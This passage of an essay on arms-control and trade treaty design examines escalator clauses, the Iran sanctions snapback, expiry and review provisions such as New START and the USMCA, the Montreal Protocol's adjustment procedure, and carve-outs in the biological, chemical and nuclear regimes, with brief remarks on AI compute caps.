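| 26 | Any other change of circumstances affects a party's security, in its opinion | Change the year's building programme, within the limits on each ship | Three months |

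Article 4 came closest to being automatic, because it set a date and a default and did not require anyone to judge a state's security needs. Britain tried to persuade Japan to accept the 14-inch gun limit. According to a U.S. State Department telegram, it also planned to ask Japan not to do anything that would lead others to invoke the escalator clause and "so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan did not agree, and the limit rose to 16 inches. The United States had designed its North Carolina class of battleships for 14-inch guns but completed them with 16-inch ones.

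A party that wanted to use Article 25 had to tell the others how it proposed to exceed the limits, and why. The parties would then consult and try to keep the departures as small as possible. They had three months from the first notice to agree on a new limit. If they did not, the existing limits would no longer bind any of them, including those that had given no notice. Each party still had to send the others the details of a new ship before laying its keel.

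### Japan's silence in 1938

By early 1938 the British and American governments had heard that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8* (1938) records a member of Parliament asking about ships of 43,000 tons, and Time reported 46,000. On 5 February the British, American and French ambassadors in Tokyo delivered notes asking for information. Japan refused a week later. According to a chronology on ibiblio, it replied that disclosing its plans would not contribute to fair disarmament while there was no limit on quantity.

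Article 25 applied only if a state outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, and the three governments could not prove that Japan had. Pierrepont Moffat described the resulting disagreement in Washington in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*. Davis thought that the United States could not certify that Japan had done so and should use Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances. The navy preferred Article 25 and wanted to act alone. Moffat pointed out that Article 26 covered only the current year's building programme, while Article 25 lifted the limits on ships for the rest of the treaty. Article 26 was easier to justify, but it did not clearly allow the larger battleships that the navy wanted.

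Hull (1938) admitted on 8 March, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship above the limits, but he still accepted Article 25 days later. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed to say that Japan's refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. Britain used the same reasoning in its note, published on 1 April, saying that it had to regard the reports as "substantially correct" because Japan had declined to say they were unfounded (Papers Past, *Navy Strength*).

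The conclusion was right, although the evidence was weak. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. It displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, so even the highest of these reports was far too low. But a government with nothing to hide might also have refused to answer. Japanese naval circles argued that a country with a weaker fleet needed secrecy, and Japan owed the three governments no information under a treaty it had not signed. If parties can treat silence as proof, they can invoke an escalator clause against any state outside the treaty that keeps its military plans secret.

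### How the limit rose to 45,000 tons

The three governments then had to agree on a new limit. The United States at first wanted none. At a meeting in London on 12 April, the French delegate warned that without a limit the continental navies would build larger battleships, and perhaps larger ships of other kinds. Lord Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, worried about Britain's separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union. Joseph Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British thought any reasonable limit, "even a high one", would be better than none.

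Hull replied in May that the United States could accept a limit of 45,000 tons, but nothing lower, and would keep the 16-inch limit on guns. When the British tried again, the U.S. State Department told its ambassador to offer them a choice between 45,000 tons and no agreed limit.

On 30 June, ninety days after Britain published its note, the parties signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons. (The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so ninety days made up its three months.) The British navy minister told Parliament that this was more than his government had wanted but the lowest figure it could get agreed. Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present and hoped that other European powers would do the same, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain that day. The Soviet Union followed in July,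 as the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938) reported, and Italy joined the main protocol in December.

### Whether the clause saved the agreement

The clause preserved some restraint. Without it, the three parties could have either stayed at 35,000 tons while Japan built larger ships or broken a treaty that gave them no right to leave. Instead, they raised the tonnage limit and kept the gun limit and the exchange of building plans. France said it would not exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did. The consultations also seem to have changed American policy, since the United States first refused any upper limit and then accepted one, largely because of British arguments.

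But the new limit barely constrained the country that had proposed it. The State Department said it had chosen 45,000 tons after studying American needs, and the Iowa-class battleships, which the United States began designing that year, displaced 45,000 tons. Britain was already planning to stay 5,000 tons below the limit. Japan, whose ships had caused the change, could still build what it liked. Fourteen months later Britain and France were at war with Germany, and Article 24 of the treaty allowed them to suspend all their obligations under it. The clause preserved cooperation among governments whose main worry was not each other, but it could not save limits that depended on Japan.

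The threat of escalation also did not deter Japan, which had begun the *Yamato* before anyone invoked the clause. Some Japanese officers claimed that the American decision would compel Japan to build bigger ships, but this was plainly a pretext. The request for information may have done more harm. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reported that naval circles in Tokyo called it an affront that had hardened the attitude of more moderate officers. This is weak evidence, because those circles had a strong motive to blame foreigners for an arms race that their own navy had already joined.

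### The reversed vote on Iran

The snapback of United Nations sanctions on Iran responded to a breach by a participant rather than construction by an outsider. In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For example, it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for fifteen years. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and provided for ending the sanctions imposed by six earlier resolutions.

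The Western governments feared that they could never restore these sanctions if Iran cheated. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. Resolution 2231 avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to restore them.

| | Ordinary vote on sanctions | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
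| A resolution would | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| If the resolution fails | There are no new sanctions | The old sanctions return |
| One permanent member can | Prevent sanctions | Restore sanctions |

Any participating state could start the process by notifying the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the thirty days ended without a resolution, the old sanctions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

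The deal also had its own dispute procedure, which could take about five weeks before a complaint reached the Council. Iran stated in the text that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments in whole or in part. The snapback changed one term, but Iran might then abandon the rest, so in this respect it resembled a right to terminate more than an escalator clause.

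### Two attempts to use the snapback

The United States left the deal in May 2018 but tried to use the snapback in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members disagreed, the Council took no action, and the United Nations did not restore the sanctions. The resolution set a precise timetable for the snapback but did not specify who would decide whether a state was entitled to trigger it.

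Britain, France and Germany were still participants. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, which it said was a response to the American withdrawal and renewed American sanctions. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran that month, the agency's inspectors lost access to the bombed enrichment sites. The three governments notified the Council on 28 August. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

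No agreement followed. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour (Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria), nine against and two abstentions. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months failed by the same margin. Both proposals fell well short of the nine votes they needed, so the outcome did not depend on a veto. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, including an arms embargo and a demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment.

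Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions, arguing that the three European governments' notification had no legal effect because they had neither kept their own side of the deal nor completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020. On 18 October 2025, the day Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Iran, Russia and China declared that it had ended. The European governments and the United States maintained that the restored sanctions bound every state.

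The reversed vote prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but the sanctions still depended on governments to carry them out. A state that considers the sanctions void may keep trading in prohibited goods. The Council's sanctions committees also work by consensus, so Russia and China can obstruct supervision.

The restored sanctions did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites. In November 2025 Iran ended an inspection arrangement it had made with the IAEA in Cairo two months earlier. War followed in 2026, and that September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. The snapback cannot explain all of this, since Israel and the United States had first attacked Iran's nuclear sites before the Europeans used it. Any further sanctions would need an ordinary Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

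### Speed, proof and deterrence

The snapback had a waiting period of thirty days, compared with ninety in the 1936 treaty and none in the 1930 clause. These differences were small compared with the other delays involved. A battleship took years to build, so a navy lost little by waiting ninety days to start a larger one. The European governments, hoping to save the deal, gave notice about six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, and the resolution did not require them to act sooner.

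| | 1936 escalator clause | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct | An outsider's | A participant's |
| What the invoking state must show | That an oversized ship exists or is authorised | That it believes there is significant non-performance |
| Evidence in practice | Reports and Japan's silence | Inspectors' reports |
| Effect | Parties may exceed the limits | Every UN member must apply sanctions |
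| How others can soften it | Agree on a new limit | Adopt a resolution with nine votes and no veto |

The quality of the evidence affected what the governments argued about. Japan admitted nothing, so the naval powers had to decide whether they knew enough to act. In Iran's case, the IAEA had published the size and enrichment level of the stockpile for years, so the argument was mainly about who had broken the deal first and who was entitled to complain. Even when inspections establish that a state has exceeded a limit, its allies may still refuse to accept the consequence.

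An escalator clause is also easier for other states to accept, because it only permits the parties to act on their own. The United States could build a 45,000-ton battleship without anyone's help. The snapback required action by states that opposed it, and they refused to take it.

Neither device prevented the conduct it was meant to respond to. The snapback may have restrained Iran for a time, since Iran waited more than a year after the American withdrawal before exceeding the limits. But Iran was also hoping that the Europeans would compensate it for the lost trade. Once the sanctions returned, the three governments had used most of their leverage and could offer only to lift them again, which would require a new Council decision.

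The expiry date made this worse. The three governments' power to restore the sanctions would have expired on 18 October 2025, so they had to give notice by mid-September or give up the threat, however the talks were going. Without that date, or with an agreed extension, they could have kept the threat while inspectors tried to return to the bombed sites.

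## Expiry, review and renegotiation

Britain, France and Germany had to restore the sanctions on Iran by a fixed date or lose the power to do so. Many treaties contain dates that put their parties under similar pressure. Who gains depends mostly on what happens if the date passes without an agreement.

Negotiators use several devices of this kind, often together.

- An expiry clause ends the treaty on a set date unless the parties extend it.
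- An extension option lets them prolong it by a short procedure, usually for a limited time, without negotiating a new treaty.
- A mandatory review obliges them to meet and consider how the treaty is working, but changes nothing by itself.
- An amendment rule sets out how they can change the terms at any time. A change usually binds only the parties that ratify it.
- An adjustment procedure lets a large majority change certain terms for every party, including those that voted against the change.

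### Why states choose a fixed term

Many international agreements have a limited duration. *(Re)discovering the continent* points out that this seems to contradict the common view that states make their promises credible by tying their own hands. Koremenos offered an explanation in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). States often know that they will gain from cooperation as a group before they know how the gains will be divided. A fixed term lets them see who benefits and then renegotiate to correct the division.

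Suppose a treaty would give two states a joint gain of 10 a year for thirty years. One of them would gain 14 a year and the other would lose 4, but neither knows in advance which it will be. If they sign for five years and then renegotiate, each will gain 5 a year from then on. Each renegotiation leaves each state 10 worse off.

| Arrangement | Unlucky state | Lucky state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
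| No treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent treaty | −120 | 420 | 150 |
| Five-year term, one renegotiation | 95 | 185 | 140 |
| Ten-year term, one renegotiation | 50 | 230 | 140 |
| Renegotiation every five years | 55 | 145 | 100 |

A government that worries mainly about the worst case would refuse the permanent treaty but accept the five-year term, at an average loss of only 10. If the loss from a renegotiation exceeded 105, however, the unlucky state would be better off with no treaty. A first term of one or two years would protect that state even better, but the parties might not be able to tell a lasting imbalance from a bad start.

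The lucky state agrees to equal shares because the treaty would otherwise end, leaving it with nothing instead of 5 a year. If the treaty continued by default, the lucky state could refuse to renegotiate and keep its 14. An expiry date therefore helps the state that is doing badly only if the other state would be worse off without the treaty.

Koremenos and two co-authors, whose work Helfer summarises, expected states to want more flexibility when the future is uncertain and when they disagree strongly over how to divide the gains. They also warned that renegotiation is burdensome. Much of the burden is political, since legislatures may have to approve the treaty again and any government can reopen points the others thought settled.

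### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 had no end date. Italy, West Germany and other states without nuclear weapons objected to giving them up permanently. They did not know whether the treaty would hold back their civil nuclear industries, whether their allies would go on protecting them, or whether the nuclear powers would disarm. This was close to the situation in Koremenos's model, and the negotiators settled on a 25-year trial period. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

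The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The treaty had 178 parties, so extension needed 90 votes, and a Canadian resolution for indefinite extension had more than a hundred sponsors. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred renewable 25-year periods, which would have given them another decision in 2020, but they did not have the votes. The sponsors still wanted to avoid a vote, because forcing an extension on a large minority would have damaged the treaty's authority. The minority could therefore ask for something in return for accepting indefinite extension. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, supported indefinite extension and proposed combining it with a set of disarmament principles.

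On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. It also adopted several promises, including a resolution on the Middle East that Arab governments had demanded.

| Promise in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | States adopted one in 1996, but it is not in force |
| Start talks at once on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons | The talks have not begun |
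| Make systematic efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals | The United States and Russia made large cuts, but no treaty now limits their long-range weapons |
| Hold stronger review conferences | The conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document |
| Work towards a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East | No zone exists, and Israel remains outside the treaty |

The 1995 conference could decide only how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty would last, so the parties did not renegotiate its terms. Any amendment needs the approval of every nuclear power in the treaty. The non-nuclear states therefore received political promises in exchange for a permanent legal commitment, and they could not later withhold an extension if the nuclear powers broke those promises. They can still refuse to agree to a review document, and many of them negotiated the 2017 treaty prohibiting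 nuclear weapons, but neither step puts the Non-Proliferation Treaty at risk.

The non-nuclear states may have given up less than it seems. Most of them want the treaty because it restrains their neighbours, so a threat to let it lapse in 2020 would have been hard to believe. In the example above, threatening to let the treaty end gets a state a better share only if that state can do without the treaty. Indonesia's proposal would have brought the nuclear powers back into negotiations every 25 years and might have won new promises from them, but it is doubtful that they would have kept those promises any better.

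### New START reaches its last day

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and its two parties could extend it for up to five more. The US Senate had approved this option as part of the treaty, so the president could use it without another vote.

The first Trump administration met Russian officials several times in 2020 to discuss an extension, as Fella and colleagues note. The administration wanted a freeze on all nuclear warheads, including those the treaty did not limit, and had pressed for China to join the talks. The two sides had not agreed when Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire. Biden offered to extend it for the full five years without conditions. The Russian parliament approved the extension on 27 January, and it took effect on 3 February, two days before the deadline.

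The short procedure kept the limits in force, but the two countries did not use the five years to replace them. They started a dialogue on future arms control in 2021 and set up two working groups. The dialogue has not met since January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, the two countries were no longer exchanging the data that a successor would have relied on. They had also used up the extension option, so they would have needed a new legal agreement, probably with the Senate's approval, to keep the treaty in force after February 2026.

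On 22 September 2025, Russia proposed that it and the United States keep observing New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that the proposal sounded like a good idea. By January he was saying that if the treaty expired, "it expires", and that he would make a better agreement, NTI reports. The United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump wrote that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to NPR's *the U.S. and Russia have no limits on nuclear weapons* (2026).

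Earlier agreements had also run out before their successors were ready. When the first US-Soviet agreement limiting long-range missile launchers expired in October 1977, each government said it would keep to the limits while they negotiated the next one. START I, a 1991 treaty on nuclear reductions, expired in December 2009. The two presidents promised to continue in its spirit, and New START entered into force fourteen months later. In both cases, the governments were already negotiating a successor and expected to finish it, whereas in 2026 they had not agreed which countries should take part in negotiations.

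### What has restrained the two arsenals since

Russia's foreign ministry said in early February that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the treaty's terms. But on 11 February the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them, according to The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits* (2026).

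The United States made no matching public promise. A few days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But in July, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov accused Washington of choosing an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

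The US Air Force has said it is ready to add warheads if ordered. According to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* (*The United States Is Ready to Put Additional Nuclear Warheads on Minuteman III Missiles*), each of its 400 land-based missiles carries one warhead but could carry more. Putting one more on each would add 400 warheads, about a quarter of the old limit of 1,550. The Air Force could also restore nuclear weapons to 30 B-52 bombers it had converted to conventional use.

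Neither country has shown clear public signs of going far above the old limits. For now, both probably have about as many deployed warheads as they had under the treaty. But without inspections or declarations, neither can confirm this, and Russia can end its moratorium without notice by claiming that the United States has exceeded the limits. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* calls a build-up possible but "by no means inevitable".

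Disagreement over who should take part has held up a successor treaty. The United States wants China included because China's arsenal is growing. China refuses because its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France must as well. A renegotiation between two countries could therefore become a negotiation among five.

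The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In early December, Lavrov said at a forum in Doha that reviving the earlier arms control agreements would hardly be useful, Kommersant reported.

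In Koremenos's account, the prospect of losing a treaty leads the parties to negotiate again. That happened in 2021, but by 2026 each government seems to have thought that it could manage without the limits, or that the other needed them more. The expiry clause let either side end the limits by doing nothing, without having to give notice or claim that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The clause didn't cause the governments to think this way, though, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed even without an end date.

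### The North American review of 2026

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) handles disagreement more gradually. It replaced a 1994 trade agreement that had no end date. During negotiations in 2017, the Trump administration proposed that the new agreement end after five years unless all three countries renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected that companies could not plan factories around such a short term. The three countries compromised on a sixteen-year term, with a joint review after six years.

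The agreement entered into force on 1 July 2020, so the review fell on 1 July 2026. Each government had to state whether it wanted a new sixteen-year term. If all three did, the agreement would run until 2042, with another review within six years. If any refused, it would still run until 2036, but they would have to review it every year until then and could agree to the extension at any point.

Canada and Mexico asked to extend the agreement, which Trump had once called the fairest and most balanced ever negotiated, but the United States refused. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Washington would keep negotiating over the agreement's shortcomings. The administration cited a $210.6 billion trade deficit with the two countries, according to Outlook India's *Trump Buries His Own North American Trade Deal*.

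The National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* explains that the USMCA's tariff preferences, rules of origin and dispute procedures all continue. The United States has not given notice of withdrawal. It could do so at any time, separately from the review, and the withdrawal would take effect six months later.

Steve Verheul, who led Canada's negotiators on the original agreement, expected the talks to continue past the US elections in November and perhaps into 2027, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Trump rejects extension of North American trade deal* (2026). The talks did continue past the elections, and the three countries had still not agreed on an extension when Trump met the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, on 18 November. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reported that Carney described the negotiations as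 "two steps forward, one step back".

The United States gave up very little by refusing. It keeps the benefits of the agreement for ten years and can ask for concessions at each review. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) warns that the United States may use the reviews to demand changes, for example on digital trade. It adds that companies may hesitate to invest even though the rules are the same. A car plant that opens in 2028 and needs fifteen years to pay for itself would operate for seven of those years after the agreement expired. The uncertainty grows with each failed review, and it probably hurts Canada and Mexico more than the United States, because their exporters depend heavily on the American market.

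It is hard to say how much of this leverage comes from the review, because the United States could also threaten to withdraw, and it already taxes some Canadian steel and aluminium on national security grounds despite the agreement. The review may even have helped by giving the administration a way to express its dissatisfaction without leaving. The three governments have up to ten years to settle their differences while the rules stay in force, a period that the parties to New START did not have.

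### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, to half the 1986 level by the end of the century. Scientists soon showed that this cut was too small. In 1990 the parties agreed in London to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

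The parties could move quickly because Article 2 lets them adjust the controls on chemicals that the protocol already lists. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the parties meet. The parties then try to reach consensus. If they cannot, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds all parties six months after the depositary notifies them, without new ratification.

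At the London meeting, the parties adjusted the controls on listed chemicals and adopted an amendment adding new ones, such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride. The adjustments took effect for every party in March 1991. The amendment needed ratifications, so it took effect 17 months later, in August 1992, and bound only the states that had ratified it.

The double majority protects both developing and industralised countries. If 140 developing and 50 industrialised countries vote, a two-thirds majority is 127. The developing countries could reach that number alone, but they would also need the votes of 26 industrialised countries. No single country has a veto. The parties have so far adopted their adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise, though the record of consensus is not proof of this.

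Several features of the problem made this acceptable.

- A small number of companies made most of the chemicals. Once they had substitutes to sell, they had less reason to resist a faster phase-out.
- Panels of scientists and engineers regularly reported on the ozone layer and on what industry could replace, so the parties had a common basis for changing the dates.
- Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for much of their conversion.
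- A government that lost a vote would face higher costs for refrigerators or solvents, but its rivals would not gain a military advantage over it.

Ratifying the protocol still requires an unusual form of consent, because a state agrees to obey future limits that it may have voted against and that its legislature has not seen. The state's main protection is that adjustments cannot add new chemicals. A state can also leave on one year's notice once it has been subject to the first controls for four years. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce the parties' decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, treating them as political commitments. Those decisions were not adjustments under Article 2, but the court's concern about delegating legislative power to an international meeting could extend to adjustments too.

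Rival powers are unlikely to give this kind of consent on the limits that matter most to them. In a treaty between two states, a majority vote is meaningless, and in a larger one neither rival would let the other's allies outvote it. They may accept a weaker procedure for technical details. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the executive council recommends a change to the lists of controlled chemicals, the change takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the parties must decide together. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had been used to poison a former Russian spy in Britain the year before.

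### When the parties disagree at the deadline

Each design leaves the parties with a different result if they cannot agree, and this result decides who can afford to wait.

| Design | Result of disagreement | Who is in the stronger position |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry with no extension left (New START, 2026) | The limits end for everyone on the same day | The party that least fears life without them |
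| Choice of duration by majority (Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995) | The majority decides for all | The majority, though it may pay for consensus |
| Joint review long before expiry (USMCA, 2026) | The treaty continues and the question returns every year | The party that uncertainty hurts least |
| Review and amendment without an expiry date (Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995) | The treaty continues unchanged | The states that the present terms favour |
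| Adjustment by double majority (Montreal Protocol) | A vote can bind the dissenters | The states that want the change |

Negotiators choosing among these designs have to decide whether it would be worse for limits to end too early or too late. If the limits lapse while the danger remains, a race may start before anyone can negotiate new ones. If the limits continue after they have stopped serving their purpose, the parties may evade them or withdraw. New START's negotiators could expect a limit of 1,550 warheads to remain meaningful for ten years. A compute cap could become outdated much sooner, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation.

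Negotiators could separate the cap from the treaty's duration. The parties might review the cap every year, keep the existing figure whenever they could not agree on a new one, and set the treaty to expire many years later. This would avoid a sudden end to the limits, but it would favour whichever party the existing figure suited best. An early expiry date would give the other party more leverage, but both would know exactly when the limits might end and could have their data centres ready for that day.

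## Carve-outs and exceptions

A government that cannot accept a limit can ask the negotiators to leave some of its activities out of the treaty from the first day, so it may not need to wait for an expiry date or a review. Such a carve-out needs no trigger or notice period, but the parties may argue for as long as the treaty lasts about whether it covers a particular laboratory, reactor or trade restriction.

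### Four forms of carve-out

| Form | Example | Who decides whether it applies | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An activity outside the treaty's scope | Nuclear fuel for submarines, which international inspections need not cover | Usually the state that carries out the activity | Nobody, unless the treaty adds a procedure |
| A permitted purpose | Research on defences against biological weapons | The state at first, though others may dispute its claim | Inspectors, if the treaty has any |
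| An exemption granted case by case | Ozone-damaging chemicals for asthma inhalers | The parties together | Experts who review each request |
| A reservation by one state | Retaliation with poison gas | The reserving state, within limits | Anyone can read the reservation, and other parties may object |

Under a purpose-based carve-out, whether an activity is lawful depends on the state's reasons for it. Growing anthrax to test a vaccine may be lawful, for example, while growing the same anthrax to fill a bomb is not. If a treaty leaves out an activity entirely, the state's reasons do not matter. Proposed limits on AI compute also contain exemptions.

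Reservations are the most visible of the four. Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, a state may make one unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others reserved the right to use them against states outside the protocol and against any enemy that used them first. Between these states, the protocol then banned only the first use of these weapons, but every government knew what the others had promised.

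A ban on reservations does not stop a powerful party from writing its own exceptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids reservations to its articles, but the United States gave itself similar exceptions through a 1998 law. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and prohibits inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

### Biological weapons and the problem of purpose

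Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a party may hold biological agents and toxins only in types and quantities that it can justify for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. This wording has lasted well because it covers pathogens that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972 and still lets states make vaccines. But the convention doesn't list agents, set quantities or provide for inspectors. A party that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or its ally may have a veto.

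The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, but it expanded its weapons programme around the time the convention entered into force. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

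A tighter definition of the permitted purpose would not have prevented the Soviet biological weapons programme, which breached the treaty under any reading. But the exception made the programme easier to hide, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant both need fermenters, trained staff and dangerous microbes. Satellite photographs could not show whether a site was making vaccines or weapons.

Defensive work raises the same difficulty. In 2001 American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to test its vaccine. American officials called both projects defensive. Critics answered that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits weapons designed to deliver germs, whatever the reason for building them. The same year the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have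 added declarations and visits. It argued that these would not detect violations and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention limits the same kind of claim

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits an even broader range of purposes, including industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The types and quantities of a party's chemicals must also be consistent with the purpose it claims. The convention helps make this test enforceable by sorting the most relevant chemicals into three schedules, with quantity thresholds for each.

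| Schedule | Typical chemicals | Limit or declaration | When inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents and mustard gas, with few peaceful uses | At most one tonne in total for each party | At every declared production facility |
| 2 | Precursors and toxic chemicals with some commercial use | A plant declares amounts above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes a year |
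| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | A plant declares production above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company may make 250 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics, but its government must declare the plant and inspectors may visit it. An army that holds two tonnes of sarin is in breach whatever explanation it offers. Inspectors can weigh chemicals and compare the result with a declaration, so they don't have to judge a government's intentions in every case.

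Quantity limits do not help with chemicals too common to list. Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because countries use enormous quantities of it to treat water and make plastics. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on opponents of the government. These attacks were violations under the purpose test, but no limit on stocks could have given warning of them.

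The law enforcement purpose has also caused trouble. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The parties did not close this gap until 2021, when they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions and against Russia's opposition, that law enforcement does not cover spraying such chemicals.

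### Nuclear fuel that leaves inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not stop states without nuclear weapons from operating nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's model safeguards agreement therefore sets out how a state can take nuclear material out of inspection for a military use that the treaty allows.

1. The state tells the agency what it plans. It confirms that the use does not conflict with any promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that it will not make the material into weapons.
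2. The state and the agency agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, when inspections will stop and what the state will report.
3. Inspections stop only while the material is in the military activity. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection.
4. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency must agree to the arrangement, but it may not demand classified information or approve the military activity. It can therefore negotiate how material leaves and returns, but has little say over whether the material leaves.

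No state has yet removed material in this way. The countries that operate nuclear submarines all have nuclear weapons, and none of them has an agreement that contains paragraph 14. In 1987 Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines, but it dropped the idea two years later. In September 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire some with American and British help, and it expects the first in the early 2030s. Brazil is developing its own under a similar clause, but it would use uranium enriched below the level that weapons need.

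American and British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. A reactor holding 500 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent would contain 465 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, so each submarine would carry enough for about 18 bombs.

Australia can offer good assurances about its own conduct. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and its allies will supply the reactors as sealed units designed to run for the life of the submarine. To make a bomb, it would have to cut open a submarine and process the fuel in a plant it does not have.

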